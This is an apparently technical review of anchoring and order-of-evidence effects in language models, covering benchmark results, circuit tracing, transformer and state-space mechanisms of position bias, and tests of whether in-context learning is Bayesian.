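A high index can be reasonable, because the number may be evidence. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT models to guess the temperature in Ottawa on a coming Sunday, given last Sunday's reading of 68°F and one person's forecast of either 60 or 76. Suppose a reader's belief about the temperature before seeing the forecast is a normal distribution around 68 with a standard deviation of 6 degrees, and the forecaster's errors have the same spread. The best estimate is then halfway between 68 and the forecast, which is 64 or 72. An ideal Bayesian reader would therefore have an index of (72 − 64)/(76 − 60) = 0.5. If the reader's standard deviation is σ and the forecaster's is τ, the ideal index is σ² / (σ² + τ²).

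The ideal index for the slot machine is 0, since its number has nothing to do with pelicans. Any pull toward that number is an error, but not necessarily an order effect. If the slot machine sentence shifted the estimate by the same amount whether it came at the start of the prompt or just before the question, the model would be distractible but not sensitive to order.

Anchoring is an order effect only if a number has a different influence when it comes early than when it comes late. If the Ottawa forecast had an index of 0.6 when placed before last Sunday's reading and 0.4 when placed after it, that would be primacy, even though using the forecast is reasonable. An experimenter can detect this difference only by moving the number while keeping everything else fixed.

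### Weaker and stronger models

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 60 questions for the comparison procedure and 40 for bare exposure. The language model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and human reviewers selected ones with checkable answers that models were unlikely to know. The team tested 11 models, usually asking each question 100 times per condition. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low anchors led to significantly different estimates and the index exceeded 0.4. Here are the results for seven of the models.

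| Model | Average index, comparison | Comparison questions anchored (%) | Bare-exposure questions anchored (%) | All questions anchored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0 | 34.2 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3 | 20.0 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 31.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
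| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33.3 | 5.0 | 22.0 |

The larger models were generally less affected, and the two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates. It isn't clear how much reasoning contributed to this. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on only about two fewer questions than GPT-4o, and Qwen3 was sampled only 30 times per comparison question, which made significant differences harder to find.

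The bare-exposure column needs more caution. Huang and colleagues compared answers with and without the slot machine sentence, and counted a question as anchored if the answers differed significantly and by more than 20% on average, in either direction. A question would therefore count as anchored even if the answers moved that far away from 114. The rates also don't measure how common anchoring is in ordinary use, because the team designed the questions to bring it out.

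None of the corrections tested on two small models removed the effect. Prompting the models to think carefully about the question raised the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.0% to 43.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. Letting them revise their answers raised it further, to 38.4% and 48.0%. Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations lowered it by 1.4 and 3 points. Asking the model to set its own standard for judging the question before answering produced the largest drop, cutting Llama's rate to 24.7%, but left Qwen's at 40.8%.

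Lou and Sun were more pessimistic about strong models, concluding that anchoring affects them more consistently than weaker ones. They took 62 forecasting questions from an online game and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each question 30 times. The prompt contained a first hint, usually a relevant fact, and then a low or high second hint, either a past extreme (such as last Tuesday's lowest share price) or another player's forecast. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people on the same questions. By their count, only 11 of 162 differences went against the hints, and nine of those came from GPT-3.5.

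A less consistent effect can still be larger, however. GPT-3.5's answers varied much more between identical runs, which can hide the direction of an effect. But when the hints were past extremes, its answers often moved further than the other models' answers. On one such question, with hints 28 apart, its average answer moved by 22.5, compared with 7.3 for GPT-4 and 3.8 for GPT-4o. This is compatible with SynAnchors, which found smaller effects in more capable models.

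The stronger models followed forecasts very closely. On one question, changing the forecast by 16 moved GPT-4o's average answer by 15.3. Some movement is reasonable, since a forecast is evidence, but the answer still moved by 15.6 when Lou and Sun told the model to ignore the forecast, which is much better evidence of a bias. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, general principles or reflection on the answer didn't reliably reduce the effect either.

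Showing GPT-4 both forecasts worked better. On the eight questions where the forecasts fell on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, its answer returned almost exactly to that value (68.5 compared with 68.0 in one case). On the other four, its answer stayed well away from the original value. This would be expected if both forecasts still shifted the estimate and the shifts happened to cancel on the eight questions. The anchor in the main experiment was the second hint, so special treatment of whatever came first can't explain these results.

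Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated evidence from distraction more directly by presenting the same number as either the output of an unrelated random-number generator or a figure from a reliable source. Most of the 50 questions came from SynAnchors. The anchors were the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5, and the index used logarithms to compare ratios instead of differences.

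When the anchor was a random number, the average index was about 0.946 for Qwen3-8B, which answered without a reasoning trace. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, and the model's estimates differed by a factor of about 2.15, so it treated a random number almost as if it were the answer. The index was only 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b and was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Jhang then asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, to see whether considering several values would reduce the anchor's effect. The index fell to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but rose to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b. These comparisons are descriptive rather than confirmatory, but they are reason enough not to use the method on every model.

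Together the three studies suggest that irrelevant numbers affect stronger models less, but that numbers presented as someone's forecast can still affect them a great deal. Some of the apparent resistance probably comes from recalling the answers. A model that can recall how many fjords Norway has can answer without relying on the anchor, and in a pilot GPT-6.1 Sol failed a check meant to screen out questions whose answers the models could already recall. A fair test of susceptibility needs questions on which the models are equally uncertain.

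### Tracing the anchor through the network

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the internal connections that carry an anchor's influence. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct value and both anchors. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that contained the low or the high anchor. The control version replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so the comparison isolated the number's effect, unlike the SynAnchors bare-exposure test. They also varied the order of the options to limit the influence of any preference for particular answer letters.

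The anchors lowered the log-odds of the correct option against the anchor's option in all four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For high anchors, the average drop ranged from 0.31 (1.3 decibans) in base Llama to 7.10 (31 decibans) in instruction-tuned Qwen.

The most direct way to find the responsible connections is activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on the control and anchored prompts, copies one internal signal from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. Repeating this for every connection would take far too long, so Owusu and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. For each connection, it multiplies the difference in the signal between the two runs by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the final log-odds are to that signal. Their most accurate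 version averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

They then took the highest-scoring connections as a candidate circuit. To test it, they kept those connections at their control values, replaced everything else with values from the anchored run, and measured how much of the original log-odds this restored. A good circuit restores most of the difference with few connections.

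Within each model, the top 5% of connections for low anchors and the top 5% for high anchors overlapped by 66 to 71%, compared with about 5% for two random selections of that size. A circuit found with one anchor also worked almost as well on the other. The models therefore seem to use largely the same connections whether the anchor pulls the estimate up or down. Some of the overlap may come from connections used generally for reading numbers and choosing letters, since the two tasks differ only in the anchor.

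Within each model, these connections were distributed across layers almost identically for low and high anchors, with correlations above 0.99, but their depth differed between families. In Llama the important connections started mostly in the earlier layers, while in Qwen they were more common in the middle and later ones. Huang and colleagues had described anchoring as a shallow effect after patching ten questions, but they tested only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, so their finding may not apply to other families.

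Instruction tuning left the depth roughly the same but changed which connections mattered. At the 5% size, a circuit found in base Qwen with low anchors recovered 92% of the difference in that model, while one found in the tuned version recovered only 29% of it there. An intervention that blocks anchoring in one version might therefore fail after further training.

The slot machine sentence always came first, so the experiment shows how an irrelevant number influences an answer but not whether its position matters.

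### A claimed proof that anchoring is unavoidable

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, did move the anchor, and they also claim to prove that primacy and anchoring are inevitable in models that read text from left to right. Their argument has three premises:

1. Attention weights are never negative, and at least one token gives positive weight to an earlier one. (An attention weight determines how much one token draws on another.)
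2. A causal mask stops every token from attending to later ones.
3. The output depends on both the content and the position of the tokens.

Ordinary language models of this type satisfy all three. The trouble is what Wu and colleagues derive from them.

They define a position's privilege as the total attention it receives from itself and all later positions, summed over all layers. They claim that the first two premises make privilege fall strictly from each position to the next. The proof overlooks that, although more tokens can attend to an earlier token, they may give more of their attention to a later one. In a single layer with three tokens, for example, the first must give all its attention to itself. The second might give 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to itself, and the third might give 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the three in order. The first token then receives 1.2 and the second receives 1.7,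 so privilege rises even though both premises hold. The claim is true if attention is uniform, but trained models don't attend uniformly.

According to the theorem on primacy, some sequence of tokens and its reversal must give different outputs. This follows almost immediately from the third premise, which already assumes that position affects the output. We also want models to respond to order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" should have different effects. The theorem does not show that a judgement must change when two pieces of evidence are swapped in a way that leaves the task the same. It also does not show that earlier items have more influence, because its definition of primacy counts any difference between the two orders, including one that favours the later item.

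According to the theorem on anchoring, the answer must carry a minimum amount of information about any number that precedes the question. The argument is that some attention always reaches the number, so some trace of it must affect the output, but later layers can cancel or ignore that signal. The suggested minimum for a typical model, 3.2 nats (a unit of information), is also impossible for many questions, because a yes-or-no answer can carry at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a choice among nine options at most 2.2.

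Wu and colleagues' experiments are more useful than their proofs. They placed an irrelevant anchor in each of eight sentence positions, with background sentences filling the other seven, and tested 12 models on 20 classic estimation questions. They report that the anchor had less effect the later it appeared, and that an exponential curve fitted this decline better than a straight line or a power law. This is evidence of an order effect in anchoring, at least on average across the models.

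Wu and colleagues also found that, among 289 people, anchoring was stronger when the number came before the background information than when it came after. They report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but their reported group averages and spreads imply an effect of about 0.79. So the human results support the predicted direction but not the predicted size.

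The 12 models include GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, and all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may not show the same primacy effect. In the biology probe, Claude Opus 5 gave a supportive result slightly less weight when it came first than when it came later, even though this model, like the others, processes text from left to right.

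## Where order dependence comes from in the model

Two parts of a transformer, the type of network behind most of the models discussed so far, give it information about the order of its input. The causal mask limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens, and the positional encoding makes attention depend on the tokens' positions. Both make order effects possible, but whether a model favours early or late evidence depends heavily on its training.

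### Two findings on their way to an answer

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers revise. For each token, the attention step in a layer computes a positive weight for every token whose information is available to it, including itself, and the weights add up to 1. The step then adds a weighted average of those tokens' information to the token's vector. Because of this addition, known as a residual connection, the vector keeps its old content alongside the new information.

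Suppose a prompt about the warehouse fire gives the petrol report, then the empty alarm log, then the question. The vectors for the petrol tokens contain no information about the log at any layer, because the log comes later. The log tokens can draw on the petrol report, so their vectors may represent something like "no alarm, although there was petrol". The model computes its answer at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on both findings. If the log comes first, its vectors contain nothing about the petrol, while the petrol vectors may reflect the log. The last token therefore draws on different vectors in the two prompts, even though the words are the same. Later layers could still produce the same answer from both, but the model's design doesn't guarantee this.

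Positional encoding also makes order matter, because swapping the findings changes their distances from the question. One scheme, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Qwen and Llama models use, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to their position, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. *LLM Biases* (2026) writes RoPE's effect on the score as a sum of cosines, which can rise as well as fall with distance, and concludes that the resulting bias need not be recency or primacy.

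### Why depth favours early tokens

A small calculation shows what the mask does without any encoding. It treats the two findings and the question as one token each, and assumes that every token spreads its attention equally over itself and everything before it. Multiplying the weights along each route from a token to the question token and adding up the routes gives that token's share of influence on the answer. In the rows with a residual connection, a token keeps half of its old content at every layer.

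| Layers | First finding | Second finding | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, attention only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3, attention only | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 2, with residual | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3, with residual | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

With one layer, the two findings have equal influence. With two or more, the first finding has more influence because it reaches the question both directly and through the second finding. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network of attention layers without residual connections, the first token's share of the influence approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, regardless of what the text contains.

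A distance penalty like ALiBi's works against this. Each layer favours nearby tokens, but every extra layer adds routes from distant ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues calculate that the most influential token lies about t/(eᵐ − 1) places back, where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the penalty. With 32 layers, that is 49 tokens back if m is 0.5 and 304 if m is 0.1, so the same design could favour the later of two short notes in one model and the earlier in another. They derive a similar trade-off for RoPE, with a much weaker decay, assuming the model relies on the slowly rotating components. They also trained small networks to retrieve a label from a list. Deeper networks favoured early items more strongly, and both encodings weakened that preference.

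Residual connections are one reason trained models don't collapse onto the first token. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer's attention step contributes in ten open models, relative to the content that tokens already hold. They used this to predict how much each position influences the next token, and checked the prediction against the model's measured sensitivity to each input token. The influence profiles were often U-shaped. The average discrepancy between predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a calculation without residual connections, on a scale from 0 (identical profiles) to 1 (all the influence at opposite ends).

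Their proofs also support a more qualified claim than *Bias by Necessity*, which holds that earlier positions always receive more attention. Each added attention layer shifts influence towards earlier tokens, while stronger residual connections, or an encoding that favours nearby tokens, shift it towards later ones, so either earlier or later tokens can end up with more influence. The proof about added layers requires that, on the whole, later tokens attend to positions no earlier than those that earlier tokens attend to. This was very nearly true of the averages they measured.

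*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that the mask and the residual connections alone produce the U shape, before any training. The calculation assumes uniform attention, like the table above, and it gives the advantage at the end of the text entirely to the very last token, which is usually part of the question rather than the evidence. In the two-layer rows of the table, the residual connection cuts the first finding's lead over the second from 2.2 to 1 down to about 1.35 to 1, but does not reverse it. For the later of two findings to count for more, attention must favour it for some other reason, such as its distance from the question or something the model has learned about the content.

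All this theory concerns the average influence of tokens on a prediction in ordinary text. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave even the link between this influence and retrieval for future work, and weighing evidence is a step beyond retrieval.

### Resetting the position numbers

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) argues that an order-dependent model can still predict almost as well as a Bayesian one. An experiment in the June 2026 version came closer to testing judgement. The team changed the position numbers given to a trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, while leaving its weights and the text unchanged. They ran 64 prompts, each containing 16 examples, in 16 orders each.

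In one task, Bernoulli prediction, the model saw a series of two-valued outcomes with a fixed unknown rate and predicted the next one, so the order carried no information. The other task made the first example relevant to the answer. In the reset condition, the token numbering restarted in every example, which kept the order of tokens within each example but removed the numbers that showed which example came first. In another condition, each example got a random offset. The loss in this table is the average negative log probability of the correct answer, so lower is better.

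| Task | Position numbers | Variance across orders | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli prediction | normal | 0.00511 | 0.616 |
| Bernoulli prediction | reset | 0.00024 | 0.636 |
| Bernoulli prediction | random offsets | 0.00534 | 0.683 |
| First example matters | normal | 0.00217 | 0.124 |
| First example matters | reset | 0.01049 | 0.660 |
| First example matters | random offsets | 0.02020 | 0.379 |

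Resetting the numbers cut the variance in the Bernoulli task about 21-fold and slightly reduced accuracy. If this is the variance of a probability, as seems likely, the probability's typical spread across orders fell from about 7 percentage points to 1.6. The random offsets did not change the variance, so disturbing the numbering is not enough to remove the order effect.

When the first example mattered, the reset raised the loss from 0.124 to 0.660, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of the correct answer from 0.88 to 0.52. The variance also rose almost fivefold, so the reset doesn't remove order dependence in general.

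The reset changes only the position numbers and leaves the causal mask in place, so the mask may account for some of the remaining variance, about 5% of the original. That 5% may understate how much order information the mask can provide. The model had both sources throughout training and may have come to rely on the position numbers because they were easier to use. A model trained without them might get the same information from the mask. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) describes the complementary test, which removes the mask from a trained RoPE model and measures how much information about absolute position survives. It treats the resulting split between sources as approximate, because removing the mask can change activations throughout the network.

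### Small transformers with no encoding

To test whether positional encoding causes the order effect, Chlon and colleagues also trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on Bernoulli sequences. They compared four encodings (learned, sinusoidal, RoPE and ALiBi) with no encoding. The variance across orders was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ with an encoding and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, without one. They conclude that the failure of exchangeability comes from the encoding and not from the architecture.

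That conclusion goes too far for the models people use. The small networks had a pooled readout, which ignores token order when there is no encoding, so the zero was built into their design. The table of influence shares shows that two layers of causally masked attention are enough to break the symmetry, so these networks presumably lacked the causal mask that ordinary language models have.

There is direct evidence that the causal mask can convey order by itself. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that a transformer with neither a causal mask nor positional encodings cannot take token order into account, and credits Tsai and colleagues (2019) with showing that the mask alone is enough. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal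 language models with no explicit encoding, found them competitive with standard ones, and were able to read a token's approximate position from the models' internal activations. They conjecture that the model infers how many earlier tokens each token can attend to, since the mask makes that number different at every position.

The ablation shows that an encoding is sufficient to create order dependence in a network that would otherwise have none, but not that it is necessary. Even the largest variance in the small networks was roughly 5,000 times smaller than Qwen's in the Bernoulli task, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the models and prompts differ. The small networks had trained entirely on sequences whose order meant nothing, and they learned to respond to order very little even though they could.

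### What training requires a model to retrieve

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trace the U-shaped curve to such demands in training. In *Lost in the Middle* (a different paper from the one by Liu and colleagues), they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on lists of 64 words. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, which makes every position equally important. Another was to repeat only the last one to seven words.

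Models trained to repeat the whole list recalled nearly every word and usually started from the beginning. Those trained on the last few words showed recency. When GPT-2 was trained on both tasks together, its accuracy became U-shaped, higher for words at the start and end of the list than for those in the middle. The Llama model trained on both tasks still recalled almost everything, but tended to start from either end of the list.

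Recency here matches what the task rewards. Primacy is harder to explain, because repeating the whole list rewards every position equally. Salvatore and colleagues trained two other architectures on that repetition task. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time into a fixed-size state, recalled the early words best. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets every token attend in both directions, recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to start its recall at any position.

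One proposed explanation for the primacy effect is autoregressive (left-to-right) processing. But T5 also writes its output from left to right, so the relevant difference would have to lie in how it reads the list. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

A further test disrupted the layers with strong attention sinks, where some attention heads put most of their weight on the first token. This lowered overall recall of the list, most of all at the first word, and removed the U shape in GPT-2. It had no significant effect on recall of the last few words. Primacy and recency therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms, at least in these models.

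Wu, Wang and colleagues also found, in small networks, that position preferences depend on both the model's design and its training data. When the relevant item was equally likely to be anywhere during training, no U-shaped curve appeared. When it was always first or last, networks with sinusoidal encoding or RoPE learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle. A network with only a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last. The mask seems to make a preference for early positions easy to learn, while a positional encoding seems to let the network learn whichever preference fits the training data.

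### Primacy without attention

State-space models have no attention and no causal mask, but they can show primacy too. They carry a fixed-size state from token to token, and each part, or channel, of it follows a rule like this:

h_t = A_t × h_(t−1) + B_t × x_t

Here x_t is the new input, B_t controls how strongly it enters the state, and A_t controls how much of the old state survives. If A_t is 0.9 at every step, less than 0.003% of an item's contribution remains after 100 tokens, compared with about 90% if A_t is 0.999. Fast decay easily explains recency, because the latest items have had the fewest steps to fade.

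In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked it to complete one of them. Accuracy was higher for statements near the start and end of the list than for those in the middle, and the dip was deeper when every statement used the same verb. When the team blocked channels with very slow decay from carrying information past the first statement, recall of that statement dropped sharply. Blocking the same number of random channels made little difference.

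This shows that the slow channels carry the first item, but they should preserve the middle items too, so persistence alone doesn't explain the first item's advantage. The empty starting state may be part of the explanation, since filling it with random values at one layer improved recall of the middle items and flattened the curve.

Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, trained an earlier state-space model, S4, to detect whether a number had appeared in a list. S4 was most accurate for numbers at the beginning, while an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, was equally accurate at all positions. Reading from left to right therefore does not always produce primacy, although it did in Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network. Morita also argues that primacy in transformers must come from the data or the task, because a transformer without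 positional encoding is insensitive to order. This argument overlooks the causal mask, which can make such a transformer sensitive to order.

The first two of these list studies test recall, and Morita's tests recognition. None of them shows how much each remembered finding affects a model's judgement.

### Training text and post-training

The order of ordinary text probably matters a great deal for judgement. Corrections usually follow the mistakes they correct, and recent words tend to be the best guide to the next one. A model that learns to predict such text has to respond to order, and may respond in the same way to evidence that an experimenter has shuffled. That response would be wrong for the shuffled prompt even though it is right on average. This explanation is hard to test on a large model because that would require retraining it on different text.

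Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also add preferences. Developers often train the assistant against a reward model, a second network that scores answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that strong reward models' scores depend on an answer's position in a list, and warns that training could pass this bias on to the assistant. The worry is reasonable, but the finding doesn't show how much of the bias the assistant acquires.

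The bias can be very large in models that judge which of two responses is better. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the responses moved the score of one such model, RRM-7B, between 75.8 and 29.6 on a test of instruction following. The paper's own judge, trained with the responses in random order, was much more stable, but the two judges differ in other respects, so the random order may not explain all of the difference. Unlike the recall tests, these tests involve judgements, but they reorder candidate answers rather than evidence.

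Qwen3 and the three versions of Ibis0 in the biology probe all come from the same network, so they presumably share a mask and an encoding. Most of them favoured the first position when weighing evidence, but Ibis0 with a reasoning trace favoured later ones. The architecture alone therefore can't determine which position a model favours.

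## Whether an order-dependent model can still be close to Bayesian

A model whose conclusions depend on the order of the evidence can't be exactly Bayesian, but it might still come close. Two groups have studied this using series of simple random observations, such as coin flips. One concluded that learning from examples in the context is not Bayesian, and the other that models can predict almost as well as a Bayesian despite their order effects. They disagree mostly about what to measure.

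### The martingale property

Under Bayes's rule, a credence must equal its own expected future value. For a series of observations, this martingale property means that the prediction for the next observation equals the prediction for any later one, averaged over everything that might come between:

P(observation n+1 is z | first n) = P(observation n+k is z | first n)

If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the second flip is 2/3 after one head. A second head would raise the prediction for the third flip to 3/4, and a tail would lower it to 1/2. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so before the second flip, the prediction for the third flip is also 2/3.

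Any model that treats the observations as exchangeable has this property. Swapping observation n+1 with observation n+k leaves the joint probability unchanged. So, after summing over the other later observations, the probability of the first n observations with z in place n+1 equals the probability of the first n with z in place n+k. Dividing both by the probability of the first n gives the equation above. A model that fails a martingale test therefore isn't treating the observations as exchangeable.

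Passing the test proves much less. Suppose a rule starts with a probability of 0.5 for heads, then moves halfway to 1 after every head and halfway to 0 after every tail. After one head it is at 0.75. The next flip will take it to 0.875 with probability 0.75 or to 0.375 with probability 0.25, which averages 0.75. The same calculation works from any starting value, so the rule has the martingale property. But it ends at 0.375 after a head and then a tail, and at 0.625 after a tail and then a head. A martingale test would not detect this strong recency effect. The discounted counts that researchers fitted to models' coin predictions pass in the same way if the discount also shrinks the prior.

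### Letting a model continue the series

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports what appears to be the first systematic test of this property in language models, in which the models continue a series themselves. The paper motivates the test with a drug trial of 100 patients. The company has results for 50 and asks a model to generate the other 50, one at a time, to help decide whether to stop early. The generated results contain no new information about the drug. If the model's prediction still drifts, on average, as it reads them, it is in effect learning from its own output, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

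The experiments used three kinds of data. The first was a series of ones and zeros with a fixed probability of a one, set at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The second was a series of numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The third was a list of patients described in words. Half had a symptom, and the disease was present in 70% of those with the symptom and 30% of those without it. The prompt gave the type of distribution and said that the observations were independent draws from it, so there was no reason to look for a pattern in their order. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

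For the number series, each model generated 200 continuations, and the team calculated three statistics:

- The first is the average of the first half of a continuation minus the average of the second half. Under the martingale property it should be zero, apart from sampling noise.
- The second compares how strongly a generated value is related to the next value and to one further along. The two relationships should be equally strong.
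- The third is the spread of the rates or means that different continuations imply. It represents the model's uncertainty about the source, and should shrink as the model sees more real data.

To decide how much noise to allow, they generated the same number of continuations from a Bayesian model, repeated this 300 times, and checked whether the language model's statistics fell within the resulting range. The choice of prior hardly matters for this comparison. With 50 observations, replacing the flat prior with a very lopsided one changed the range by about 0.0001.

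On the ones and zeros, continuations half as long as the observed series mostly passed, with GPT-4 the main exception, while those twice as long failed more often. On the normal data, even short continuations clearly failed in every model except GPT-3.5, in the setting with a mean of −1 and 100 observations. On the patient data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian range. On the third statistic, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would, while that of Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude from these results that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

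The long continuations are the weaker part of the evidence, as the team partly acknowledges. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into some other behaviour, such as repeating itself, the chance of at least one slip is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. A model could fail the long test through occasional lapses while following Bayes's rule closely the rest of the time. The failures on short runs of normal data are harder to explain this way. However, all the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the team suggests that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on the simplest task.

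The test also provides almost no evidence about whether the order of the real observations matters, because the team reshuffled them before generating each continuation for the first two statistics. A model could predict heads at a steady 0.8 after one order and a steady 0.4 after another. Its continuations would be stable in both cases, so the pooled results would pass both checks despite an order effect of 40 percentage points. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model is order-invariant, although the failures do show that the models were not exchangeable.

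The more recent *From Drift to Coherence* extends the test to ordinary questions. It has models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with their previous answers in view, and finds that their probabilities drift during the first few answers. This drift resembles the commitment effect that Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found when a model could see its own earlier choice.

### Measuring the loss instead

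Chlon and colleagues accept that language models fail exact tests of exchangeability. They reply that a forecaster is scored on the probability it gives to what actually happens, and isn't directly penalised if it would have answered differently had the evidence come in another order. They therefore ask how much worse a model scores than a Bayesian.

The score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. It also has a meaning in data compression, since an event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so a worse forecaster needs a longer code. If b is the Bayesian prediction and q the model's, and outcomes follow b, the expected excess loss on one observation is

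KL(b, q) = Σ b(y) × log[b(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions are the same and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. With natural logarithms it is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Over a whole series, the expected excess is the sum of the one-step values.

The central result of the paper splits this loss into two parts. Let q_g be the model's prediction when the evidence comes in order g, and let q̄ be the average of these predictions over all the orders in use. The Bayesian prediction b is the same for every task-preserving order. For any outcome y,

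log[b(y) / q_g(y)] = log[b(y) / q̄(y)] + log[q̄(y) / q_g(y)]

Multiplying by b(y), summing over the outcomes and averaging over the orders turns this into

average of KL(b, q_g) = KL(b, q̄) + J

J = Σ b(y) × [log q̄(y) − average of log q_g(y)]

J can't be negative, because the logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. It is the cost of order, the extra loss from using a single arrangement at random instead of averaging the predictions from all of them. In the warehouse example, where the correct credence in a deliberate fire is 0.571, two sets of position factors give these values in nats:

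| Factors for first and second place | Credences in the two orders | Average loss of single orders | Loss of the averaged prediction | Cost of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 (recency) | 0.40 and 0.70 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.54 and 0.54 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0 |

Almost all of the first reasoner's loss comes from the order of the evidence, and averaging its answers over different orders removes that part. The second reasoner gives the same slightly wrong answer in every order, so averaging can't improve it.

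The proof does not require b to be Bayesian. It holds for any distribution that stays the same across orders, including one that puts all its probability on the correct answer. Averaging the predictions over orders therefore gives a lower log loss than a single order does on average, however poor the model. This gain measures order dependence and is not evidence that the model is close to Bayesian. Only the size of KL(b, q̄), or of the total, can show that.

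### How far apart two orders can be

Chlon and colleagues also prove that a model with a small average loss can't have large order effects all the time. The distance they use is the total variation between two predictions, which for a yes-or-no claim is simply the difference between the two probabilities. An inequality due to Pinsker says that the squared distance between b and q_g is at most half of KL(b, q_g) in nats. Two orders g and h can't be further apart than the distance from q_g to b plus the distance from b to q_h. Squaring that sum, using the fact that (x + y)² is at most 2x² + 2y², and averaging over independently drawn orders gives

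average of distance(q_g, q_h)² ≤ 2 × average of KL(b, q_g)

This guarantee is loose because the bound limits the squared difference. An average loss of 0.011 bits, the lowest the paper reports for a pretrained model, is 0.0076 nats, and the bound then allows a typical (root-mean-square) difference of 12 percentage points between two orders. At 0.039 bits, it allows 23 points. Guaranteeing a typical difference of at most one point would require an average loss below 0.00005 nats. The actual differences may be much smaller than the bound allows, but checking this requires comparing orders directly.

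### Coins, digits and straight lines

The main measurements compare the Qwen2.5 models with exact Bayesian predictions on three kinds of series. In the first, the model is given independent symbols, either two-valued or four-valued, and predicts the next. In the second, it is given pairs of digits in which one is a noisy linear function of the other, and predicts the missing half of the last pair. The third is like the second but has two input digits instead of one. The table gives the excess code length in bits for one prediction.

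| Series | Observations | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols | 256 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Four symbols | 256 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Line, one input | 100 | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| Line, two inputs | 100 | 0.318 | 0.325 |

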